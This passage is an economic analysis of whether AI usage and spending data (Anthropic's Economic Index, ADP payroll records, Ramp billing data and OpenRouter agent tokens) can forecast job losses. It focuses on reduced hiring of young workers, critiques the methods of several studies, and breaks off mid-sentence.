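Knowing exactly how much in wages AI displaces would not be enough to predict whether employment will rise or fall. That also depends on factors that invoices and token logs don't record: the elasticities of substitution and of demand, how fast firms create new tasks, how evenly AI affects the tasks in each job, and how much pay adjusts instead of headcount.

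Industry studies could supply some of these figures, and the most useful is probably the elasticity of demand. In an industry like payroll services, where customers buy about the same amount at any price, lower costs bring little new work, so growth in the number of tasks AI completes is a fairly clear warning of job losses, even if AI spending in that industry is falling.

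## Do task categories show labor being replaced?

Invoices don't show how much AI spending replaces people, but the Anthropic Economic Index offers some evidence by separating automation from augmentation. Economists at Stanford have compared its categories with payroll records for millions of US workers. Ramp has also begun to publish which departments buy AI and how AI use varies over the week.

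### How a conversation becomes an occupational task

Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service and its API for its February 2026 data. Claude matches each transcript to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in around 800 occupations. For example, a request to fix a bug in the retailer's checkout page could go under "modify existing software to correct errors". That task counts toward the occupations that normally include it.

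The occupation associated with a task may not be the user's own. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in spring 2026, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude for other kinds of work. If a manager has Claude write a small program, the Index records a programming task, even if no programmer would have been involved.

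The API sample also covers only customers who buy directly from Anthropic, so it leaves out all use of other developers' models and the large share of business use that goes through cloud marketplaces.

### What counts as automation

Claude also assigns each transcript to one of five patterns (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). Two of them, directive conversations and feedback loops, count as automation. "Translate this document" is an example of a directive request, while in a feedback loop the user delegates the task but returns with corrections, such as a request to make an email more casual. The other three patterns, which include working on a draft together, count as augmentation. Anthropic's instructions also tell Claude to choose "none of the above" liberally, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025),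 an earlier version of the Stanford payroll study.

A feedback loop can be hard to distinguish from joint work on a draft, and the measured automation share depends partly on which model classifies the conversations. Appel and colleagues classified the same August 2025 chat conversations with two versions of Claude. The automation share was 45% with the older version and 49% with the newer one.

A more serious limit is that the transcript ends when the model replies. If Claude processes a refund for the retailer, the task is labeled "directive" no matter what happened to the employee who used to handle refunds. The label also stays the same if a colleague later finds a mistake and redoes the refund by hand.

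Most of the people who type the requests also still have work. In Anthropic's survey, the users who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a job. They may be right about their own prospects, but more than a third of all respondents thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. The usage data will not show it if those junior workers lose their jobs or are never hired.

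### The fall in API automation

Appel and colleagues classed 77% of API use in August 2025 as automation, compared with about half of chat use. Automation still dominated the API in November, when Anthropic found that office and administrative tasks had risen three percentage points to 13% of API records. The increase suggested that firms were automating routine work such as managing email and processing documents.

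Then, in the February 2026 data, the API automation share "decreased sharply", though Anthropic gives no figure in the main text. Other findings in the same report suggest more automation, so the fall may not mean that businesses had started to take work back from the model. Sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled their shares of API use in three months. Coding also continued to move from chat to the API, which Anthropic described as a move toward more automated workflows.

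The most likely explanation is a change in what each record contains. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits a job into many smaller calls, and the Index labels each call as a separate task. Anthropic uses this to explain why coding was spread over so many task categories, but it could also explain much of the fall in automation.

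For example, a programmer at the retailer asks Claude Code to add a gift card option to the checkout page and leaves it to work alone. The agent might make 30 calls to complete this one delegated job, and one of them might contain only an error message and half a repair. Seen alone, that call could look like joint work on a draft, or have no clear purpose. Suppose the Index starts with 1,000 API records, of which 770 count as automation, and then gains 1,000 calls from coding agents, of which 300 count. The automation share falls from 77% to 53.5%, although no customer is delegating less.

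Anthropic reports that augmentation rose only slightly in API traffic, which supports this reading. The shares add up to 100%, so if automation fell sharply, most of the lost share must have gone to "none of the above". Fragments of longer jobs would produce that result, whereas a real return to collaborating with the model would have raised augmentation instead. Some of the fall in automation may still be real, since a programmer who steers Claude Code one step at a time is collaborating with it.

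The spring 2026 data are inconclusive because Anthropic changed its methods again. It now samples continuously instead of for one week per report, and it gives no overall API automation share in the main text. It also rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than other conversations, and about two-thirds of the difference came from users delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Delegation therefore probably increased as agents spread, even while Anthropic's API measure of it was falling.

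Chat data have a similar weakness. Their automation share fell four points between August and November 2025, as much as it moved when Appel and colleagues switched classifiers. A new classifier or product can shift the share as much as a real change in behavior, so forecasters can't treat it as a steady series. The labels may still work for comparing occupations, since a new classifier or product will often shift many occupations in the same direction.

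### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory made such a comparison for Anthropic in March 2026. They looked at how much of each occupation's work AI could do and how much it was already doing, and called the result observed exposure.

Massenkoff and McCrory began with exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. They counted a feasible task as covered if Claude's usage records showed enough work-related use of Claude for it. They gave fully automated use full weight and augmentation half weight. They then averaged the results across the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

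Suppose a support employee spends 40% of her time on routine questions, 20% on difficult replies, 20% on updating records and 20% on inspecting returned goods. A model could speed up everything except the inspections, so 80% of the job is feasible. If Claude answers the routine questions by itself and helps people draft the difficult replies, and nobody uses it for the records, the job's observed exposure is 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%. It would rise to 70% if updating records became fully automated too.

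Language models could feasibly do 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no coverage.

Part of the gap is a delay in adoption, which a forecaster could hope to track as it shrinks. Some feasible tasks face legal limits, need software that firms have not yet connected, or require a person to check the result. Authorizing drug refills, for example, is feasible by Eloundou's rating but did not appear in Claude's records. Another part of the gap comes from the method, which counts a task as uncovered if firms give it only to ChatGPT. The method also gives augmentation half weight, so an occupation that used Claude as an assistant for every feasible task would reach only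 half its feasible score.

Observed exposure has had modest success as a forecast so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth projections for 2024 to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional ten points of an occupation's observed exposure. The 2023 exposure scores alone have no such relation to the projections. But agreement with official projections is a weak test because, as Massenkoff and McCrory point out, those projections have been little better than simply extending past trends.

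The study also measures actual unemployment, using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI has risen only slightly compared with workers who have no exposure, and the difference could be due to chance. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it might miss smaller effects.

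The evidence is stronger for hiring of workers aged 22 to 25. They started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such decline. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school, and household surveys don't record job changes precisely.

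### What payroll records add

Payroll records cover far more young workers than the household survey does. ADP, a payroll company, serves firms that employ over 26 million people in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. ADP supplied the data, supports the researchers' lab at Stanford, and can review the paper to protect confidential information.

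The economists sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou's exposure scores and compared employment with its level in November 2022. They found no general displacement. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there are now 890, which is 19% fewer than the 1,100 there would be if their employment had kept pace with the other occupations. By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

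Employers did this by hiring fewer young people. Young workers' departure rate fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in less exposed ones, so dismissals don't explain the gap. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, although the records exclude bonuses and shares. A forecaster who waited for layoffs or pay cuts would have missed most of the change.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used the Economic Index to examine which kind of AI use was associated with the employment losses. They estimated how employment growth across occupations related to each of three measures, holding the other two constant: the automated share of Claude use, the augmented share and total use. The table, based on the Index's March 2025 release, shows the percentage-point difference in growth associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

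| Age group | Automation | Augmentation | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 | −2.0 |

Of the three, only automation has a statistically significant relation to young workers' employment. Among workers in their forties, only augmentation is significant, and it is associated with employment growth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues pooled three later releases of the Index, which include API traffic, the automation figure for the youngest group was −8.4. The ranking of occupations by automation therefore seems much steadier than the automation share itself.

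Once the economists accounted for how people used Claude in an occupation, the amount of use added little information about young workers' jobs. This is a reason for caution about using token volume as an indicator of automation.

This comparison doesn't show that automation labels can forecast employment. The estimates cover changes since November 2022, but Anthropic's first usage data date from the winter of 2024–25. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's monthly update on the same project, shows that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs has been below its level of a year earlier in every month since October 2023. The decline was therefore more than a year old before the labels existed. Reduced hiring could also lead to more automation, since a team that has stopped hiring juniors may give its routine work to Claude. A better test would use the March 2025 labels to predict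 only later changes in employment.

Payroll data also arrive quickly. By late July 2026, ADP Research had published its June figures, in which young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower than a year earlier. In July it was 3% lower. A usage series would have to lead employment by more than a few weeks to be useful.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. People in exposed occupations differ from other workers in many ways, and some of those differences could have hurt young people's job prospects even without AI. The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after various adjustments.

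| Adjustment | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates, which rose sharply from March 2022, explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result, and leaving out technology firms changed it only slightly, so it isn't just a correction after the technology industry overhired during the pandemic.

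Adjusting for education cuts the gap by at least half, and in the larger set of firms the remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects the labor market, because language models are best at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the adjustment removes some of AI's real effect. They therefore treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the ends of a range. That is reasonable, but payroll data can't show where in that range the true effect lies. The estimates for automated use aren't adjusted for education, so they could shrink too.

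Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Young workers in them gained about 13 points on those in unexposed occupations during the pandemic and then lost ground, so part of the later decline could be a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the relative position of exposed occupations had already returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then fell another 17 points. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) in June, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." A persistent decline is less likely to come from a temporary shock, but it could come from a lasting change other than AI, such as damage to young people's education during the pandemic.

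The size of the effect outside ADP's clients is also in doubt. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's data. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. ADP's sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the whole economy, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to employers outside the sample.

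The November 2025 version led with a 16% relative decline, estimated after removing changes that affected a whole firm at once. The August 2026 version instead leads with the simple comparison, which gives 19%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that improvements to their data made the firm-adjusted estimates more sensitive to the choice of method, though those estimates still show a relative decline. The widening from 15% to 19% is measured the same way at both dates, so the change of method did not cause it.

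There is good evidence that fewer young people are getting white-collar jobs exposed to AI, and automation is probably contributing. AI's share of the 19% decline is much less certain and could be well under half.

### Which departments are buying

In November 2026, Kharazian introduced figures from Ramp's card and billing data that divide AI spending by the department that buys it. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of classified spending in October, although their spending was below its summer peak. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

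Support teams' share of spending rose so much that they must have spent much more, unless Ramp changed which payments it classifies. If they had spent the same amount in both months, total classified spending would have had to fall by 94%, but total AI spending reached a new high in October. A few very large buyers could have caused most of the increase.

Customer support is a natural place to look for labor substitution because it ranks second in observed exposure and many of its tasks already appear in automated API traffic. Kharazian thinks the money may be going into chatbots and expects them to use cheaper models. If they do, a dollar of support spending could replace more labor than a dollar of engineering spending. In the earlier example, processing a refund for 13 cents replaced $2 of work.

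But the series rose too late to be an early warning of the job losses in the payroll data. The November 2025 version of the payroll study had already found that employment of young customer service workers had fallen considerably since 2022, yet support made up less than 1% of classified AI spending on Ramp as late as June 2026. Either AI had little to do with the earlier decline, or firms were paying for support AI in ways that Ramp's figures did not include, perhaps through helpdesk vendors that are not on its list.

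### The weekend test

If agents were working around the clock without human direction, their token use should be spread evenly over the week, with one-seventh (14.3%) on each day. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share of token use was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of card transactions was 6.5%. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, with Kharazian, 2026) concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

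The data show a working-week pattern, and Anthropic found something similar. The personal share of Claude chats rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends, and Claude Code and the API follow a similar pattern from a lower base. The step from that pattern to human supervision is weaker. Suppose that a fraction *a* of all tokens comes from agents that run evenly all week, and that Sunday's share of the remaining tokens is *h*. Then

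Sunday's share = *a* × 14.3% + (1 − *a*) × *h*

If *h* is 6.5%, the same as for card transactions, agents running all week used about 42% of tokens in late 2025 and none by the third quarter of 2026. But *h* is probably lower for AI use, because people are more likely to shop on Sundays than to do office work. If *h* is 3%, the agents' share fell from 60% to 29%, though they would still be using about as many tokens as before if total volume doubled. Even if nobody else used AI on Sundays, their share in the third quarter could not have exceeded 44%. The test therefore rules out the possibility that these agents used most business tokens that quarter, but it gives little idea of how far below 44% their share was.

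Agents that need no supervision may also run mostly during working hours. Software that processes invoices runs when they arrive, mostly on weekdays, and an AI assistant at a payroll bureau gets questions when clients are at work. Neither needs an employee to start it, but both would look human-directed in Ramp's data. Even when an employee starts a job, they may supervise it very little, as in the Claude Code sessions with a single prompt. Agentic tokens became the majority on OpenRouter over roughly the same period that Sunday's share on Ramp was falling.

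The drop from 9.8% to 6.3% could also reflect a change in who uses AI. Programmers at startups, who often work on weekends, were probably a larger part of the total in 2025 than they are now. Companies that capped token budgets in the spring may have stopped agents that employees used to leave running until Monday. A more direct test would be to measure how long agents keep working after the last human message, which AI developers could do from their own logs.

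A firm can also replace labor with agents that people supervise closely. A senior programmer who starts four agents on Monday morning and checks their work in the afternoon uses tokens only on working days, but her employer may still decide it doesn't need to hire a junior programmer.

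## Do companies that spend more on AI employ fewer people?

Two 2026 studies by Ramp's economists, both based on payment records from its customers, seem to conflict. In January, Stevens concluded that firms were replacing freelancers with AI at a small fraction of the cost. In June, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) concluded in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* that the firms spending most on AI per employee later hired more people. Both results could be true, but each is weaker than Ramp's summaries suggest.

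### From freelancers to AI

Firms can hire freelancers by the job on online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* explains that these marketplaces are a sensible place to look for early substitution of AI for workers because the jobs are well defined and a firm can let a contract lapse without paying severance.

Stevens followed firms that had bought freelance work in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' spending that went to seven freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

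Those totals don't show that AI caused the fall. To test whether it did, Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces just before ChatGPT's release. He reasoned that the firms that relied most on freelancers had the most to gain from AI. If AI was replacing freelancers, these firms should have cut freelance spending and raised AI spending more than the least reliant firms did.

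By the third quarter of 2025, the group most reliant on freelancers had cut the freelance share of its spending by about 15 percentage points more than the least reliant group, and had raised its AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimated that for each dollar of freelance spending lost, AI spending rose by $0.03 in the most reliant group and $0.30 in the next group, where the estimate was statistically significant only in the final quarter. These cost ratios can be used to convert AI spending into displaced wages.

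### How solid is the three-cent figure?

The published numbers are inconsistent. Stevens puts the saving at 20 to 25 times, but $0.03 per dollar implies about 33 times. The changes in spending shares, 0.8 points against 15, imply about 5 cents per dollar, or a saving of 19 times. This may be because Stevens took the 3 cents from a simulation that resampled the firms 500 times, and the simulation's typical result need not match the ratio of the two averages. A forecaster who used 5 cents instead of 3 would predict that the same AI spending displaces about 40% less in wages.

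A bigger problem is that the groups already differed before ChatGPT. The most reliant firms had spent a significantly larger share of their money on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their freelance share was already falling. Stevens replies that the later drop was much larger and lasted. But he also chose the groups by their spending in a single quarter. A firm in the middle of a large freelance project that quarter would land in the top group, and its share would fall when the project ended, with or without AI. Every firm in the sample was buying freelance work at the start, so some would have stopped in any three-year period, and Stevens gives no normal rate of stopping for comparison.

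He also dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022, but OpenAI released it on November 30. His model counts July to September 2022 as the first quarter after the release, although that quarter ended before either date. This hardly affects the 2025 estimates, but it means he loses a quarter he could have used to test whether the groups were already diverging.

Stevens's data omit two kinds of AI spending, which makes AI look cheaper than it is. He counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as AI vendors, because he could not reliably identify payments for the AI products of Google, Meta and Microsoft. He also can't observe what firms spend internally on using AI, such as on computers or the engineers who maintain the tools. Suppose a firm used to pay a freelancer $100 for an article, and now a marketing employee who costs $50 an hour spends an hour drafting it with a model, which costs $3. The firm saves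 47%, but Ramp's records would show a saving of 97% because they omit the employee's time.

Other evidence supports the direction of the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which writing jobs on one freelance platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%, so freelancers overall may have lost less than writers did.

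Replacing freelancers also explains little of these firms' AI spending. Their freelance share fell by 0.52 points while their AI share rose by 2.85 points. At 3 to 30 cents of AI spending per dollar of freelance work replaced, the lost freelance work accounts for about 0.5% to 5.5% of the new AI spending. The rest may have replaced employees, replaced nobody or paid for new work. The freelance data don't distinguish between these possibilities.

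### Headcount at heavy spenders

The June study covers whole companies. Kharazian and his coauthors matched Ramp's customers to workforce records from Revelio Labs, which compiles employment histories from online professional profiles. The matched sample has 21,559 US firms with at least five employees.

A firm counted as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. This rule leaves out one-off experiments by single employees. The economists measured intensity by dividing the firm's AI spending over those three months by its headcount just before adoption. The top third of adopters by this measure are the heavy spenders and the rest are the light spenders, although the final sample does not split in exactly that proportion.

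| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median headcount growth in the year before | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| AI spending per employee per month | n/a | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Effect on total headcount | n/a | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
| Effect on entry-level headcount | n/a | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |

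The table shows that adopters were growing faster than other firms before they bought any AI, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms that would later adopt AI at a similar intensity but had not yet done so. For example, a startup that began paying for AI in January 2024 might be compared with one that began in January 2025, but only until the second startup started paying. The method assumes that the two would have grown at the same pace if neither had adopted AI.

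The estimated headcount gains depend heavily on the comparison group. Compared with firms that never adopted AI, light spenders appear to have gained 6.5% in headcount and heavy spenders 12.6%. Compared with later adopters, the light spenders' gain disappears, while the heavy spenders' gain shrinks only to 10.2%.

Heavy spenders increased headcount in most kinds of work, including sales (10.3%), administration (7.8%), engineering (7.3%) and customer service (6.3%). The entry-level share of their staff rose by 1.15 percentage points. Information, which includes software, internet and media companies, was the only sector with a statistically significant gain. Headcount there rose by 13.4%, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 27%.

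Kharazian published the result in his newsletter as *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, though the subtitle did not promise that any particular reader's job was safe. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* advises young people to choose an employer that uses AI over a similar one that doesn't. The data could support that advice even if AI had no effect on hiring, because firms that buy AI tend to be growing.

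### Did AI cause the growth?

Later adopters are a better comparison than firms that never adopt, but they don't solve the selection problem, because each firm chooses when to start. About a third of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with under a tenth of other firms. Suppose a startup raises $10 million in March, buys coding tools in April and hires ten people over the following year. A similar startup does all of this a year later. The two companies look alike before March, so the method attributes the first startup's growth to AI, although the money paid for both the tools and the staff. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* cautions that many of the firms in the study are startups that have to grow.

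Kharazian and colleagues adjusted only for sector. They say that adding more controls in earlier versions did little to improve the match between the groups before adoption. In 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months they checked, heavy spenders' headcount differed from the comparison group's by more than chance would usually explain. Light spenders had no such months.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. For a firm of the group's average size, a 10.2% gain means about 2.7 extra employees, who would cost roughly $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. At $33.67 per employee per month, the same firm's AI bill is about $11,000 a year. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) questions whether such small spending could have caused so much hiring. Firms did spend more over time, and a cheap coding tool could in principle let a small company launch a product that pays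 for several new jobs. But AI spending could also just be a sign that a company has money and ambition.

The 10% growth figure is an average over all the months after adoption, although Ramp describes it as growth over two years. Early months count for more because more firms have reached them. The estimated gap widens from 2% after three months to 21% after a year and 57% after two years. Kharazian and colleagues think this may be because firms take time to find uses for AI and build them into their routines. But a startup that spends its funding on staff over two years would produce a similar curve.

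The 57% also depends on an unusual set of firms. The study includes only firms whose first three months of AI spending ended by the end of February 2026, so the last possible month to adopt is December 2025. The effect two years after adoption can be estimated only by comparing adopters with firms that have not yet adopted, so the adopters must have started by November 2023. These early adopters bought AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, and the firms they are compared with waited until at least late 2024.

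### Most of the workers are at the light spenders

The study measures intensity as spending per employee, so small companies are more likely to count as heavy spenders. Adoption requires spending at least $100 a month, which is $20 per employee at a firm of five. A firm with 193 employees would need to spend about $6,500 a month to match the heavy spenders' average per employee. The "heavy" group therefore consists largely of small firms, where a single hire can raise headcount by several percent.

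Just before adoption, the heavy spenders had about 44,000 employees in total, and the light spenders had about 768,000. A 10.2% gain at the heavy spenders is about 4,500 jobs. The light spenders' estimated change was only −0.6%, but because they employed so many more people, that is a loss of about 4,600 jobs, enough to cancel the gain.

The true figure could easily be zero, because the estimate's margin of error runs from a loss of about 28,000 jobs to a gain of about 20,000. The calculation is also rough, because the study counts every firm equally and the effect may differ between small and large ones. Even so, with a range that wide, the study can't show whether adopters as a group added or lost jobs, so its conclusion that the results run counter to predictions of broad job loss is too strong.

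Entry-level workers' share of employment at the light spenders also fell, by a statistically significant 0.52 percentage points. This result is closer to the payroll evidence on young workers than the 12% headline figure is.

### What happens at large firms

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, November 2026) handles the selection problem better. It examines 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code. GitHub began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to companies in January 2023. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and so has a stake in how people see Copilot.

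At large companies, legal, security and purchasing teams must approve new software. Before Copilot existed, these firms had already set dates for those teams to meet and review their GitHub contracts. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy chance to buy Copilot months before a firm with a review in October, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for it.

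A year after the review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot, and their monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower. Assuming only the extra adopters changed their hiring, Raymond and Dillon estimate that it fell by 29% a quarter at those firms, but the estimate is imprecise, with a range from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Hiring of experienced engineers did not change detectably, though those hired had more experience and more graduate degrees.

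Two checks support the result. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring. Reviews after the launch had no effect on accountant hiring, which a general budget freeze would also have reduced.

The study also shows how misleading simpler comparisons can be. The table gives three estimates for the same set of firms.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
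|---|---|---|
| Each adopter before and after it bought Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters and non-adopters, before and after November 2022 | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Firms past their contract review and firms still waiting | −7.6% | −1.6% (not significant) |

From the first two rows, a researcher could conclude that AI creates jobs if they looked at headcount, or that it destroys them if they looked at hiring. Adopters had hired heavily in 2021, so their headcount stayed high while their hiring fell back. Ramp's June study used headcount. Its comparison with later adopters is better than either of the first two rows, but firms still chose when to adopt.

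Headcount also responds slowly when hiring changes. The average firm in the Copilot study had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or about 2% of the technical workforce, which is too small to detect reliably. A forecaster comparing AI spending with headcount would see no effect for a year or two after hiring slowed.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) also found losses among junior staff. It used Revelio's records, as Ramp's economists did, but counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By this measure, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had adopted by March 2025. Within six quarters from the start of 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired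 fewer people. Senior employment kept to its earlier trend.

This conflicts with the 12% rise in entry-level jobs that Ramp found, most likely because the two studies define adoption differently. Firms that advertise for AI specialists are much larger than average, while Ramp's heavy spenders average 27 employees. But the timing is a weakness, because the fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If so, AI affected hiring before many firms were paying for it.

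*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reviews some of this research, cites a Danish study that found no decline in early-career jobs that was specific to workplaces that had adopted AI. It also cites a study that linked Copilot adoption to more hiring of entry-level software engineers, the opposite of Raymond and Dillon's result. Copilot adopters were already growing faster, which may explain part of that link.

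Surveys of employers mostly report small effects. In the four-country executive survey in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), about 90% of firms said AI had not affected their employment over the past three years. In the Census data behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2% of firms reported reducing employment. Yet employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into business functions or invested in it for their operations. The 734 executives surveyed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones to expect more technical jobs. This difference is consistent with the growth of small adopters in Ramp's data and with large firms hiring fewer juniors.

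### How both Ramp results can be true

Freelancers do not appear in a company's headcount. Suppose a software startup with 27 employees pays freelancers $2,000 a month to write help pages and test its product. It replaces them with AI tools that cost $60 a month, then hires three employees after its sales improve. The January study would show the startup spending $0.03 on AI for each dollar it cut from freelance work, while the June study would show its headcount growing by 11%. Neither study would record whether the freelancers found other work.

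The two studies also differ in scale. Freelance marketplaces took less than 1% of spending in the January sample even before ChatGPT, so firms could stop using them with little effect on their total demand for labor. The June study covers everyone on staff, so it includes jobs that come from lower costs and higher sales.

Neither study covers the adopters' competitors. If the startup won its new customers from a rival, the rival may have cut four jobs while the startup added three. Ramp's method would count only the gain, or exaggerate it if the rival was in the comparison group. Total employment also depends on how many new companies start. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* reports that existing startups now run with fewer people, while the number of active startups in the industries most exposed to AI has risen by about 7%. Together, these changes leave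 total employment about the same.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list other difficulties with comparing adopters and non-adopters, including poor measurement and anticipation. Both could affect Ramp's result. A firm that gets AI through a Microsoft contract may look like a non-adopter in Ramp's records. If later adopters slow their hiring while they wait for AI tools to arrive, firms that have already adopted will seem to be growing faster than they otherwise would.

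Ramp has the data to check whether the firms that dropped freelancers were the ones that later hired employees, but it has not published that analysis.

### A heavy spender in 2023 and in 2026

The workforce data in the June study end in February 2026, about five months after the share of agentic tokens on OpenRouter began to rise. Kharazian and colleagues found that headcount gains took 6 to 12 months to appear. If agents affect employment at a similar speed, most of their effect would come after the data end.

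Spending at the top has also moved far beyond the level the study calls heavy. By October 2026, even the median paying firm on Ramp spent about half the heavy spenders' early average, and the median in the top 1% was $10,200 per employee per month. A firm that spends $34 per employee is mostly buying software subscriptions for its staff. At $10,200, AI costs the firm about as much per employee as a well-paid employee's salary, so the firm has a much stronger reason to ask whether it needs both the AI and the employee.

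## Does growth in AI agent use come before a fall in hiring?

Companies whose share prices tend to rise when people use AI agents more later advertise fewer jobs than similar companies. Borri and colleagues, who documented the 204-fold rise in agentic tokens on OpenRouter, published this result on November 24, 2026. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether token data predicts employers' demand for labor. It also covers months missing from Ramp's workforce data, when agents came to make up most of OpenRouter's traffic.

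The four economists work at Luiss University, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, the University of Rochester and Yale. OpenRouter licensed the token records to them and benefits from interest in its data.

### From weekly tokens to job advertisements

OpenRouter's records are anonymous, so the economists could not compare each company's use of agents with its hiring. They used share prices instead, reasoning that these combine what many investors know and believe about which companies agents will affect.

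They began with growth in OpenRouter's agentic tokens from one week to the next. The series is jumpy, with a standard deviation of about 36% a week. They then estimated an equation for each listed company over 26 weeks:

Share return = constant + agentic beta × growth in agentic tokens + market beta × market return + unexplained part

The market term removes the part of a company's return that follows the market. The agentic beta is how much the share price still moves when agentic tokens grow faster. A negative beta means that the shares do worse in those weeks than the market's return would predict. Health companies had the most negative average beta, and their shares returned about 0.47% less in a week when token growth was one standard deviation higher. Makers of consumer durables, such as cars and household appliances, had the most positive average.

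The economists recalculated each beta at the end of every month and rescaled them so that the results describe a difference of one standard deviation in beta. That is roughly the gap between a typical company and one with a higher beta than five-sixths of the others.

The hiring data come from Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements from employers' websites and job boards. The economists matched employers' names and subsidiaries to listed parent companies, which left 34.8 million US postings at 1,784 companies, about 18% of Lightcast's total from January 2022 to July 2026. They measured growth as

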